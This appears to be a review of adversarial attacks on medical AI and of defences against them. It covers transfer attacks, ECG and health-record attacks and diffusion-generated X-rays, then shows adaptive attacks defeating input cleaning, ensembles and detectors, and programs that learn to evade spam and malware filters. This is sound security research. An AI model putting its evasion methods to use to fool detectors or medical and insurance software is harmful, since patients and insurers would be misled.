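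Attacks on eye and chest models transferred much better when the surrogate and target had both been pretrained on ImageNet. Even when the surrogate had a different design from the target, its attacks cut the pretrained eye model's AUC to 24%, compared with 55% when both models had started from random parameters. On pathology slides, attacks transferred less well with pretraining. Bortsova and colleagues noticed that transfer increased most where pretraining had also most improved ordinary performance, which rose by eight points for eyes, three for chests and none for pathology. They favour the explanation that networks which benefit from pretraining keep more of what they learned from ImageNet, so they also share more of the same weaknesses.

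Separate training data gave some protection, but a hospital that trains a pretrained model on a small private collection may get less than it expects. When Bortsova and colleagues trained an eye model on about 3,900 images and prepared the attack on ten times as many images from other patients, the target's AUC fell from 88% to 13%. In the same test, the chest model's AUC fell only from 69% to 58% and the pathology model's from 79% to 73%. Attacks on small models with random starting parameters had almost no effect, although the small eye model had an AUC of only 61% before the attack.

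All these attacks limited brightness changes to 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 2.6 grey levels. In the first study, the researchers could already see the changes on X-rays when they compared them side by side with the originals. Larger changes generally did more damage but were easier to see, and the team concluded that black-box attacks on medical systems may not be very easy. Most white-box results, including the finding that medical models are more fragile than others, are therefore weak evidence of how likely an attacker without access to the model is to succeed.

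The researchers advise developers of high-risk systems to keep design details secret and to consider avoiding popular designs, public datasets and standard pretraining. They acknowledge that this could reduce performance. In their eye task, giving up pretraining would have lowered AUC by eight points.

### Pathology slides and foundation models

Network design also affects how much an attacker can achieve. *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues, 2022) compared ResNet with a vision transformer. ResNet is a convolutional network, which builds up its analysis from small neighbourhoods of pixels. A vision transformer divides the image into squares and relates every square to all the others. The researchers trained both on slides from 897 kidney cancer patients and tested them on 249 patients from another hospital, where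 both identified the cancer type with an AUC of about 96%.

Under white-box projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks with budgets of 0.00025, 0.00075 and 0.0015, ResNet's AUC fell to 91.9%, 74.9% and 42.9%, while the transformer's fell only to 94.4%, 90.8% and 82.7%. On a harder stomach cancer task, ResNet's AUC dropped from 78.2% to 0% at the largest budget. At the same budget, an attack that only queries the model succeeded on 24% of image tiles with ResNet and 3% with the transformer.

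Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues concluded that pathology products should use transformers. But the transformer's advantage over ResNet nearly disappeared at a budget of 0.1, where PGD succeeded on 64% of tiles with ResNet and 61% with the transformer. They considered such attacks less relevant because a person might notice them. Yet in their visibility test, which covered one doctor and three tiles, the doctor began to detect the noise at about 0.19 for ResNet and 0.13 for the transformer. A change of 0.1 could therefore well go unnoticed, though the test was too small to settle the question.

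If the smallest perturbation budgets refer to the usual pixel scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.0015 is about 0.4 of a grey level. Ordinary image files store whole grey levels, so rounding would erase the change if an attacker had to save the altered slide.

Work on foundation models has since weakened the case for transformers as a defence. A pathology foundation model is a large network, usually a transformer, trained on huge numbers of slides without diagnostic labels. It converts an image into a list of numbers, called features, on which other developers train small classifiers. Wang and colleagues attacked the features directly by searching for a pattern that, when added to an image, changed its features as much as possible. The attack required no information about the diagnosis or the small classifier.

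Wang and colleagues prepared the pattern on one model, UNI2-h, and applied it unchanged to six others. Accuracy at classifying tissue fell from 97.2% to 25.5% with Virchow2 and from 96.4% to 48.7% with Prov-Gigapath. The pattern also cut the accuracy of two convolutional pathology networks on a set of lung and colon images, from 92.8% to 46.9% and from 83.1% to 20.0%. They suggest that it transfers so well partly because it contains spots resembling cell nuclei, which all pathology models learn to rely on.

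An attacker can also tailor a pattern to a particular image, but the pattern then loses most of its effect on other images. Patterns optimised for individual tiles reduced UNI2-h's accuracy on those tiles from 97.4% to 0%, but when the team reused them on new tiles, the model still classified 95% correctly. When the team made one pattern for each tissue type, accuracy on new tiles of the matching type was 29.8%. The universal pattern reduced accuracy to 12%.

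These results resemble those on shared pretraining, but on a larger scale. The team downloaded all seven foundation models from a public website, and an attacker could do the same. If many hospital products use the features of a few public models, an attacker could prepare an attack on those products without access to any of them.

However, an attack on whole slides, which pathologists use for diagnosis, did less damage. Wang and colleagues added a pattern to every tile of whole slides, then asked SlideChat, a model that answers in text, questions about them. They made the pattern using SlideChat's own image encoder, so the attacker had inside knowledge. Overall accuracy fell from 54.2% to 49.1%. The largest drop they highlight, from 79.3% to 60.6%, was in predicting whether a breast cancer has oestrogen receptors, which guides the choice of hormone treatment. The team argues that the disruptions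 accumulate across a slide, but the modest overall drop suggests that combining many tiles absorbs part of the damage. However, SlideChat was right only about half the time before the attack, so it had less accuracy to lose.

### Heart traces and health records

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's voltage over time, and clinicians read it as a smooth line. An attack that changes each point of the trace separately, as PGD changes pixels, creates small square steps that no heart would produce. Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, therefore added a smoothing step that averages the change at each moment with the changes around it before adding the result to the trace.

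The program includes the smoothing in its gradient calculation, so it searches for changes that are still effective after the averaging. Smoothing a finished PGD attack would work less well, because a change that alternates between +10 and −10, for example, averages out to almost nothing.

Han and colleagues tested the smooth attack on a network that sorts short ECG recordings into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that can lead to stroke), other rhythms and noise, with an average accuracy of 88%. With full access to the network, they changed its answer for 74% of the recordings it had classified correctly. Two specialists judged that, on average, 246.5 of 250 altered traces belonged to the same class as their originals. When asked to tell altered traces from real ones, the specialists were right 95% of the time for ordinary projected gradient descent (PGD) and 62% for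 the smooth attack, where guessing would give 50%.

*ECGadv* (2019) reports a similar result from a set of 48 original and altered traces. Three cardiologists gave every altered trace the same label as its original. All of these attackers edited a recording after the device had made it. *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (2021) notes that earlier attacks of this kind were software simulations, and that other researchers had struggled to inject a precise signal through a real sensor because of background noise. A stolen or intercepted recording is therefore a more plausible target than the electrodes on a patient's chest.

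Health records constrain an attacker in other ways. A reader can see a new diagnosis code as easily as any other entry, so the attacker has to make the change plausible. An insulin prescription in the record of someone without diabetes could prompt questions, and an invented blood result may conflict with the laboratory's own copy.

Because a code is either present or absent, the attacker's search also changes. An attacker who may add three codes from a list of 1,000 has about 166 million combinations to choose from, and the gradient is only a rough guide to which would work best. The attacker could instead try every code on its own, keep the most effective one, and repeat this twice. That takes about 3,000 queries, though it may miss three codes that only work together. Requiring the record to stay clinically plausible, as *SurvAttack* does, would shrink the list.

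Finlayson and colleagues suggest that an attacker could choose billing codes that are each truthful but together produce an unusually high payment. They say that "upcoding", in which a provider looks for the codes that pay the most, is arguably already an attack of this kind on payment software. Their analogy does not show how easily anyone could manipulate a clinical risk score.

### Attacks built with an image generator

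A more recent family of attacks does without a perturbation budget and uses an image generator to keep the altered scan realistic. Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, used Stable Diffusion, a program that creates images by removing random noise step by step under the guidance of a text description. Their attack works as follows:

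1. An encoder compresses the original X-ray into a compact code, and the program adds random noise to the code.
2. A text encoder converts a short description of a chest X-ray, which includes a placeholder word, into a list of numbers.
3. The generator uses these numbers as guidance while it estimates and removes the noise. A decoder then converts the result back into an X-ray.
4. The disease classifier scores the new X-ray. The program calculates how changes to the text encoder would affect that score, adjusts the text encoder and tries again.

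The generator and the classifier stay the same throughout. The program selects the version closest to the original X-ray among those that fool the classifier.

The team compared this with FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. They used three network designs and two tasks, detecting atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) and identifying several diseases at once. The table shows the AUC.

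| Task and network | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis, DenseNet | 79.3% | 49.9% | 45.3% | 45.0% | 38.9% |
| Atelectasis, ResNet | 75.6% | 73.3% | 74.5% | 68.9% | 56.5% |
| Atelectasis, EfficientNet | 67.8% | 64.9% | 66.3% | 53.4% | 40.3% |
| Several diseases, DenseNet | 83.2% | 52.3% | 56.4% | 53.7% | 48.8% |
| Several diseases, ResNet | 78.1% | 51.6% | 50.3% | 53.8% | 45.3% |
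| Several diseases, EfficientNet | 79.9% | 52.3% | 49.6% | 50.8% | 44.4% |

The diffusion attack did the most damage in all six comparisons. It also kept the images closest to the originals, with an average structural similarity of 0.91 (1 means identical), compared with 0.81 for PGD and 0.52 for FGSM.

There are good reasons to doubt that the attack Pal and colleagues tested is stronger than a well-tuned gradient attack. As a basic check on such studies, Bortsova and colleagues say that a white-box attack with many steps should beat one with a single step. In this study, PGD, which takes many steps, did less damage than the single-step FGSM in three of the six comparisons. Finlayson and colleagues used PGD to reduce the AUC of their chest classifier to 0% with changes too faint to see, whereas the FGSM and PGD images in this study were visibly noisy and still did less damage. Pal and colleagues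 do not state the budgets they used, so readers cannot tell how well they tuned these attacks.

It is also unclear which images the AUC figures cover. The team writes that it kept successful images for evaluation. But if every X-ray in the atelectasis test had crossed the classifier's threshold in the wrong direction, every diseased image would have scored below every healthy one, giving an AUC of 0% instead of 39% to 56%.

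The attack counts as a failure of the classifier only if the altered X-ray still shows the same disease. A clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the altered atelectasis images and, according to the abstract, for 73.8% of those in the test with several diseases. The generator may therefore have changed the medical content of about a quarter of the images in the second test, and the classifier could have been right to change its answer for those. Pal and colleagues describe the clinical check as initial and say it needs more radiologists.

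The study also tested defences, with figures that match the EfficientNet model for several diseases. Under the diffusion attack, blurring the image raised the AUC from 44.4% to 45.8%, and JPEG compression raised it to 46.5%. Adversarial training raised it to 49.4% when half the training samples were adversarial and to 53.6% when three-quarters were. At best, adversarial training recovered only about a quarter of the AUC that the diffusion attack had removed, and about a third of what PGD had removed.

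The attacker in this study has full access to the classifier, because the program needs its gradients. Pal and colleagues leave for future work the question of whether the images would also fool a classifier the attacker has never had access to. That question matters most for judging the threat to a commercial product.

### Swapping the image instead

In 2018, Finlayson and colleagues explained why an attacker might slightly alter a patient's scan instead of swapping it for another patient's, even though a swap needs no gradients or surrogate models. Eye photographs, X-rays and pictures of skin are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so an insurer's software could compare each new image with the patient's earlier ones, or search past claims for duplicates. These checks could expose a swapped scan, but a slightly altered one would pass because it still shows the patient's own anatomy.

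They also argued that a dishonest doctor could choose borderline cases. Specialists often disagree about these, so an auditor looking at the image would struggle to prove the software's answer wrong. Their main example starts from the real case of a Florida dermatologist sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. If an insurer required software to confirm the need for surgery, a doctor like this could alter borderline photographs until the software did so. In another hypothetical case, a company running a drug trial alters scans so that software measures smaller tumours, and the images still look genuine when the company publishes them.

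This reply is convincing for fraud but weaker for attacks meant to harm a patient. In the fraud cases, the attacker is the person who would normally notice the error, whereas in ordinary care a radiologist reading the scan can still see the disease and overrule the software. The reply also depends on identity checks, which Finlayson and colleagues described only as something developers could build. Where nobody compares images, swapping them is easier and more reliable.

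A third option is to edit the scan so that a disease appears or disappears. Bortsova and colleagues considered this less likely in 2020, because realistic edits were hard to control and could require a lot of training data. Image generators have since become much better, and researchers have altered scans well enough to deceive radiologists. An attacker who can do this can mislead both the doctor and the software with one image, and has less need for changes that only the software detects.

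## Tests of imaging defences against attackers who adapt

Most of the models in these experiments had no defence. Developers can harden a model through adversarial training, clean each image before the model processes it, combine several models in an ensemble, or add an adversarial detector that rejects suspicious images. All four can look effective against attacks that were not designed to overcome them. Adaptive attacks are a harder test because they are designed around the defence, and most defences that independent researchers have tested this way have failed.

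### Adversarial training and its cost

Adversarial training has the best record of the four. Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences in 2018 and could not disprove the claims for the two that relied on adversarial training alone. But those claims were modest. One model classified 47% of attacked photographs correctly, and the other classified 15% correctly when the attacker could change each pixel by only half as much. A model trained only against small changes to every pixel also gains limited protection against changes measured in other ways.

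Training against a weak attack can even do harm. One defence in the study, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel's brightness with a row of on/off values. Its developers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues cut this to 30% with a stronger attack, whereas adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50%. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues later found that many such combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020).

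Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. In *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems*, Gerhart and Iyangar (2025) trained a ResNet-50 network on images of skin lesions. They report that adversarial training reduced the success rate of evasion attacks by 58%, lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 12% and made training take about 1.8 times as long.

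The defence lowers accuracy for every patient but protects only those whose images an attacker has altered. If both figures are percentage points and all errors are equally serious, attackers would have to alter at least one image in six for the defence to prevent more errors than it causes.

These figures are weak evidence. Gerhart and Iyangar describe only one attack in their methods, the image-poisoning tool Nightshade, and they give no budget for the evasion attacks. The diffusion attack study suggests that the benefit may also be smaller against other attacks.

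### Cleaning the input

Input cleaning is meant to remove the attacker's changes before the image reaches the model. A program might compress the image, blur it or round each pixel to one of a few brightness levels. This removes some of the changes, but it can also seem more effective than it is because it disrupts the attacker's gradient calculation.

Suppose a program cleans images by rounding each pixel's brightness to the nearest tenth. A pixel at 0.43 becomes 0.4, and so does one that the attacker has raised to 0.44. The gradient through the program is therefore zero, which leaves projected gradient descent (PGD) with no direction to follow. Athalye and colleagues solved this by running the cleaning program as usual but leaving it out of the gradient calculation. They calculated which way the cleaned pixel would have to change to raise the loss, then moved the original pixel the same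 way. After enough small steps, the pixel passes 0.45 and the program rounds it to 0.5. The method works because a cleaned image has to stay close to the original to be useful.

Other programs crop, resize or redraw the image at random, so the attacker can't predict the exact result. The attacker can still average the gradient over many random versions and look for a change that works on most of them.

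Athalye and colleagues used these methods against five types of cleaning, including JPEG compression and rounding. The developers had reported more than 60% accuracy under attack for the strongest types. The adaptive attacks reduced accuracy to 0% and produced the attacker's chosen label every time.

Learned cleaning programs did somewhat better, but not well. PixelDefend uses an image generator to redraw each image as a more typical one. Its developers claimed 46% accuracy under attack, but an adaptive attack reduced that to 9%. A similar defence based on another kind of generator held up better on handwritten digits, where the attack succeeded 45% of the time.

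The pathology attack by Wang and colleagues, which took a blurring filter into account, suggests that medical images offer no special protection here.

### Combining several models

An ensemble runs several models on the same image and averages their outputs or takes a vote. Defenders hope that an image that fools one model will not fool the rest. If an attack fooled each of three models 40% of the time, and the models failed independently, it would fool all three only 6.4% of the time.

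In practice, the failures of models in an ensemble are related, because models trained on similar data often share weaknesses, as the transfer experiments on medical images showed. An attacker who knows the models can also attack them all at once by looking for a change to the image that raises their average loss. Athalye and colleagues note that a combination of defences is usually not much stronger than its strongest member.

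Two of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues defeated in 2020 were ensembles. One trained its members to give different outputs, and the other combined networks that stored their numbers with different precision. The researchers defeated both partly by running the attack with a more suitable search method or better settings, such as enough steps.

### Why attacks on medical images looked easy to catch

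Detectors seemed especially promising in medicine. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) attacked classifiers for diabetic eye disease, collapsed lung and melanoma. With a budget of 1/255, PGD reduced accuracy to 0% on the eye and chest images and 0.4% on the skin images. Attacks on everyday photographs often need a budget of more than 8/255.

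That comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. The medical classifiers had only two labels, so the attacker needed only to reverse the answer. The attacks on photographs had to produce one particular wrong label out of many, which is harder.

Ma and colleagues offer two explanations for the fragility of medical models. One is that medical images contain complex biological textures, and maps of the pixels that most affect the output cover large areas unrelated to the diagnosis. The other, which they give more weight, is the size of the networks. Developers usually take a network designed to recognise a thousand kinds of object and train it to answer a much simpler medical question. The loss of such a network rose steeply with small changes to medical images but stayed fairly flat with small changes to everyday photographs. But the team used the same network design throughout, so it did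 not test whether a smaller network would be more robust.

The same attacks were easy to detect. The detectors used features, the intermediate values that a network computes from an image. One detector used kernel density, which measures how densely the features of clean training images cluster around those of the new image. Its AUC was above 99% for all four types of attack on all three kinds of image. Another detector, trained directly on the features, had an AUC above 98%. Its AUC was 100% when it was trained on one type of attack and tested on the others. On everyday photographs, leading detectors often scored below 80% against some of these attacks.

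One detector did worse, achieving only 64.8% against the single-step attack on skin images. It used local intrinsic dimensionality, which measures how quickly the number of an image's neighbours grows with distance.

Ma and colleagues attribute the high scores to the simplicity of the features. A medical image typically activates a small part of the network's internal map, often around the lesion. The attack creates activity far outside that area, so the altered image stands out. In a photograph of a cat, by contrast, a large part of the map was active even without the attack, which moved the network's focus only from the ear to the face.

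The study did not include an attack designed to evade the detectors, but Ma and colleagues predicted that future attackers might produce features indistinguishable from normal ones, and so fool both the classifier and the detector.

### An attack that keeps its features ordinary

Yao, He and colleagues built an attack of this kind in *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks* (2020). They extended the work and gave a full proof in *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (2023).

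The proof explains why ordinary attacks leave such a clear trace. In the final step of a two-class network, the program multiplies each feature by one weight for each diagnosis and adds up the results. If p is the probability that the network currently gives to the diagnosis the attacker wants, the gradient of the attacker's loss for one feature is:

(1 − p) × (weight for the other diagnosis − weight for the wanted diagnosis)

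The attacker moves against this gradient to lower the loss. Suppose a feature has a weight of 0.5 for the wanted diagnosis and −0.3 for the other. The gradient is −0.72 when p is 0.1 and −0.08 when p is 0.9. It shrinks as the attack succeeds but never changes sign, so the attacker tries to push the feature upwards at every step. After many steps, the feature can end up far above any value a clean image would produce.

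With more than two classes, the direction is fixed only for features whose largest weight is for the diagnosis the attacker wants. The attacker changes the features indirectly, through the pixels, so they follow this pattern only approximately. Yao and colleagues found that different attacks pushed the features in similar directions.

The proof applies to everyday photographs too, so it does not explain why medical attacks are easier to catch. To investigate the difference, the team measured how far it could push the features by changing each pixel by at most 1/256, or about one grey level. In one late layer, the average feature value for eye images rose from 0.375 to 2.048. For small everyday photographs, it rose only from 0.190 to 0.264. The eye images had far more pixels, which may explain part of the gap, but the 2023 study reports the same contrast after adding chest X-rays and larger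 photographs.

Yao and colleagues realised that an attacker could use the same sensitivity to steer features back to normal. They ran clean training images with the diagnosis the attacker wants through the network and recorded their features at each layer. They then fitted a density, a smooth estimate of how common each combination of feature values is. The density consists of several overlapping bell-shaped humps because clean images do not all resemble each other.

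The attack adds a penalty to its usual loss for every layer where the altered image lies far from the nearest hump. It measures distance relative to the hump's width, so a deviation counts for more where clean images vary little. Suppose clean images average 2.0 on some feature, with a standard deviation of 0.5. An ordinary attack might push the feature to 6.0, eight standard deviations from the average. With the penalty, the attack can reach a lower loss by stopping near 2.5 and fooling the classifier through small changes to many other features.

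The table shows the results for eye images under PGD with a budget of 1/256. The last two columns give the share of attacked images that each detector caught when it also flagged 10% of clean images.

| Detector | AUC, ordinary PGD | AUC, with penalty | Caught, ordinary PGD | Caught, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 100% | 4.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Kernel density | 99.4% | 73.4% | 98.6% | 13.2% |
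| Neural network | 100% | 58.6% | 100% | 8.2% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 99.6% | 73.2% | 98.6% | 35.5% |
| Support vector machine | 99.8% | 23.1% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Bayesian uncertainty | 61.9% | 35.9% | 9.1% | 0% |

The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an image's features lie from the average for clean images, relative to their usual spread. The neural network and the support vector machine (a simpler kind of classifier) learn to distinguish the features of clean images from those of attacked ones. The uncertainty detector measures how much the output varies when parts of the network are switched off at random, and it performed poorly from the start.

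The attack still fooled the diagnostic classifier on 99.5% of the test images, though there were only about 220. Flagging 10% of all images at random would have caught more attacks than the neural network detector did. All six detectors together would have caught at most 57% of the attacked images and could have flagged between 10% and 60% of the clean ones.

Results were similar on brain CT scans, but the kernel density detector did better on chest X-rays, still catching about half of the altered images. Attacks on small everyday photographs were much harder to hide. Even an attack with a budget of 8/256 reduced the Mahalanobis detector's AUC only from 91.4% to 82.7%. On chest X-rays, a similar attack with a budget of 1/256 reduced it from 100% to 0%.

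Yao and colleagues also compared their method with four earlier adaptive attacks. An attack aimed at the kernel density detector reduced that detector's AUC on eye images to 51.6%, but the neural network detector's AUC stayed at 95%. Their method weakened all the detectors at once. One row of the comparison is identical for eye and chest images, which looks like a copying error, so the exact margins are uncertain.

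### The defender's next move

The detectors in these tests were trained on ordinary attacks. Yao and colleagues do not report retraining any of them on the new attack, so the results show only how the detectors perform against an unfamiliar method before retraining.

Retraining might have helped considerably. An AUC of 4.2% means that the Mahalanobis detector usually rated attacked images as less suspicious than clean ones, because the attack had moved their features closer to the average than those of clean images. A defender could reverse the ranking, which would give an AUC of 95.8%, or flag images that were either too unusual or too typical. The attacker could then aim for a normal distance from the average rather than the smallest possible one. The study tested neither move, so it does not show who would win over several rounds.

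### What the attacker needs to know

In the main tests, the attacker knew all the classifier's parameters but not which detector was in use or how it worked. The attacker also had clean training images, which the method needs in order to fit its densities. Keeping the detector secret would not reliably protect a hospital against someone with this much access to the classifier.

The team then tried a weaker attacker, who knew only the network's design. This attacker trained a surrogate on the same data as the target and had a budget of 4/256, four times that of the stronger attacker. The table shows the results for ResNet-50.

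| Measure | Eye, ordinary attack | Eye, with penalty | Chest, ordinary attack | Chest, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis AUC | 100% | 9.1% | 95.4% | 85.9% |
| Kernel density AUC | 98.7% | 78.0% | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| Neural network AUC | 100% | 43.8% | 99.5% | 79.5% |
| Attacks that fooled the classifier | 83.2% | 68.2% | 85.8% | 76.4% |

The attack still worked fairly well on eye images, but on chest X-rays the detectors kept most of their ability. The chest X-ray result may depend on the network, because the Mahalanobis AUC there fell to 8.6% with an older design called VGG-16. In every case, hiding the attack also made it less likely to fool the classifier. An attacker without the original training data would probably do worse still, since attacks on medical models generally transferred less well between models trained on different patients.

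An attacker who also knows the detector can do much better. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) studied this case on everyday photographs in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*. The obvious approach is to minimise the sum of the classifier's loss and the detector's suspicion score, but this can use up the allowed changes to an image on making the suspicion score extremely low while the classifier still labels the image correctly.

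Bryniarski and colleagues avoided this by working on one goal at a time. If the classifier still gives the right answer, the next step targets the classifier. Otherwise, it targets the detector. Before each step, the attack removes the part of the change that would affect the other goal, so it does not undo earlier progress.

The new attack was tested on four published detectors that nobody had yet defeated. It reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% and the detector's AUC to below 50% in every case. The developers of one detector had reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time. With the same limit on how much an image could be changed, the new attack succeeded every time when that detector was set to flag 5% of clean images, and 93% of the time when it was set to flag half of them.

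None of these four detectors was built for medical images. But the method doesn't rely on anything specific to photographs, and Yao and colleagues found medical features easier to manipulate. Tramèr proved that reliable detection is nearly as hard as robust classification, which is another reason to doubt that a better detector would solve the problem.

### The record of published defences

The medical detectors' failure fits a wider pattern. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues defeated seven of nine defences, including the detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality that Ma and colleagues later applied to medical images. This detector failed even against attackers who knew nothing about it, as long as their images made the classifier very confident in the wrong answer.

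According to Tramèr and colleagues, developers had tried adaptive attacks on almost none of their own defences examined in 2017. The share tested this way rose to about a third in 2018 and to nearly all by 2020. Yet the team defeated all thirteen defences it selected from leading conferences, lowering their accuracy well below what the developers had claimed.

Some developers had tested their defence with an attack that defeated an earlier one, but had not adjusted the attack to the new defence. Others had optimised a measure that did not reliably indicate success, so even a perfect search could have missed adversarial examples. Many of the developers' attacks were more complicated than necessary, and the ones that finally worked were always simpler. The team concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own analysis.

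Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the sample was not random. They do not claim that the underlying techniques are worthless. But developers have a strong incentive to see their defence succeed and may stop looking for weaknesses once their own attacks fail, so a claim that a defence works is more convincing when someone else has tried to break it.

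According to Athalye and colleagues, a test is suspect if a single-step attack does better than one with many steps, if a black-box attack does better than a white-box one, or if an attacker who can change images without limit still fails on some of them. In each case, the attack is probably not working properly, and the model may be no safer than it was without the defence.

### Recent medical defences

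Not all medical researchers have adopted these standards. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2025) presents a detector for radiology and eye images that requires no extra model. It adds faint random noise to an image and compares the classifier's output before and after. Noise hardly affects the output for a clean image, but it can disrupt a carefully calculated perturbation and push the output back towards the correct diagnosis. The detector repeats this eight times, takes the median and flags the image if the output has moved too far.

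The researchers tested the detector on chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and eye photographs, using three network designs and four standard attacks. On average, it caught 94.8% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of clean ones. These averages exclude attacks that failed to change the diagnosis. In a chest X-ray test that included them, the detector caught 86.1% of attacked images, though missing a failed attack does little harm.

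The attacks were probably easier to catch than a determined attacker's would be. Each stopped as soon as the classifier's diagnosis changed, which left the image so close to the boundary between the two diagnoses that a little noise could restore the original one. An attacker could continue until the classifier gave the wrong diagnosis with high confidence.

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska did not test an adaptive attack. They claim an "inability to craft an adaptive attack" against their method, arguing that it is difficult to make an attack resist noise. But a standard way to do this is to average the gradient over many random versions of an image. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues used this technique against a defence that randomly resized images, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0%. The defence's developers had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". One of the thirteen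 defences defeated in 2020, *The Odds are Odd*, also relied on how a classifier's outputs respond to random noise.

Nobody has reported trying to evade the new detector, so none of this proves that it would fail. But its high detection rate is little evidence of how well it would perform against an attacker who knows how it works.

The skin study by Gerhart and Iyangar has the same gap. Its best defence combined adversarial training with JPEG compression, filtering and noise removal, and blocked 72% of adversarial images. The researchers describe no attack that took these cleaning steps into account. It is also unclear how much accuracy the model lost, because they report both that it kept 89% of its original accuracy and that it lost only 3%. Two papers cannot represent the whole field, but they show that researchers can still publish medical defences without this test.

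### One altered scan in 10,000

Even a detector that no attacker could evade would be hard to use if attacks were rare. Suppose an attacker alters one scan in 10,000, and a detector catches every altered scan but also flags 10% of clean ones, the false-alarm rate in the tests by Yao and colleagues. Among 10,000 scans, it would raise one true alarm and about 1,000 false ones. At a hospital that processed 500 scans a day, staff would have to check about 50 false alarms daily and would find an altered scan about once every 20 days, so they would have good reason to start ignoring the alarms.

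Even at the lower false-alarm rate of 3.0% reported for the noise detector, there would be about 300 false alarms for each true one. To bring false alarms down to the number of true ones, the detector could flag only about one clean scan in 10,000. None of these medical studies used enough clean images to measure a rate that low.

False alarms may also fall mainly on patients with rare diseases. Yao and colleagues used their fitted density to detect unusual images, and it separated scans with artificial lesions from clean scans with an AUC between 85% and 99.7%, depending on the number and size of the lesions. This could help find rare abnormalities, but a detector of unusual features could also mistake a rare disease for an attack.

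A larger share of alarms is genuine where attacks are more common. If one in 100 images submitted with insurance claims were altered, the noise detector would raise about 95 true alarms and 297 false ones among 10,000 images at its reported rates, so roughly one alarm in four would be genuine. An insurer might find those alarms worth investigating. However, a dishonest provider who submits many claims has more chances to learn which images raise an alarm, and the reported rates were measured against attackers who did not try to avoid detection.

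## Programs trained to get past security filters

A dishonest provider learns a little about an insurer's detector each time it accepts or rejects an image, and a program can gather that information much faster than a person can. Researchers have studied such programs for about twenty years, mostly by using them against spam and malware filters.

### Propose, score and update

These programs work in a loop. The program submits a variant of a message or file, the filter returns a verdict or a score, and the program uses that result to adjust its next variants. The simplest programs keep a list of changes that worked. In reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the changes, and training adjusts its parameters to make rewarded choices more likely. The trained network can then alter messages or files it has never processed before.

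An attacker can learn to get past a filter much more easily if the filter reveals a numerical score. Suppose a filter blocks any email that scores above 0.90, and a spam message scores 0.97. Three small changes, tried separately, would give scores of 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99. After these three attempts, an attacker who can see the scores knows that the first change helps and can build on it. If the filter returned only verdicts, all three messages would be blocked and the attacker would learn almost nothing.

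### Adding words to spam

*Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) measured how easily spammers could defeat a filter by adding words typical of legitimate email. Lowd and Meek tested naive Bayes and maximum entropy filters, which both give each word a weight, add up the weights in a message and block it if the total exceeds a threshold. They trained the filters on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users, then scaled the weights so that the median blocked message was 1 point above the threshold. Adding 20 words with a weight of −0.05 each would therefore get about half of the blocked spam through.

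Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because spammers were already using them. Words that were common in news articles or online discussions but rare in spam worked much better, and the spammer could find them without sending test messages to the filter. Sending test messages improved the choice of words further. The program first found a message that the filter only just blocked, so that a single helpful word could change the result. This let it learn more from the filter's yes-or-no answers.

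The table shows how many added words it took to get half of the blocked spam through, with the number of test messages in brackets.

| Attacker's method | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing public texts | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Finding any helpful words | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Finding the most helpful words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when no one was attacking it, but it was easier to defeat with test messages because it gave some words very large weights.

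Lowd and Meek thought it reasonable to send 100,000 test messages to get 10 million emails past a filter, but thought that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts. Their companion study, *Adversarial Learning*, defines the attacker's task as learning enough about a filter to defeat it, which can take far less information than copying it exactly.

### Turning verdicts into a gradient

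An attacker who receives only verdicts can also train a surrogate model that provides scores. Hu and Tan (2017) did this with two neural networks in *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN*. The first network, the generator, altered descriptions of malicious programs. The target detector labelled the altered descriptions as malicious or harmless, and the second network learned to reproduce those labels. The researchers could then calculate a gradient through the second network and use it to improve the generator.

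Hu and Tan described each program with 160 yes-or-no entries showing which system functions it used. Their generator could add functions but not remove them, because removing one might break the program. They tested six types of detector, using about 180,000 programs. Even when the attacker and the detector were trained on different data, the share of malware caught fell from 92–95% to at most 2.1%.

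The imitation had to be updated regularly. When the researchers trained it only once, on ordinary programs, and then ran a simpler gradient attack, one detector still caught 91% of the altered malware. The altered descriptions had become so unusual that the imitation no longer predicted the detector's output well.

Hu and Tan also let the defender retrain the detector on the altered examples, after which it caught all of them. The attacker then updated the generator, and detection fell to 0% after a single pass through the training data. This happened in all ten rounds.

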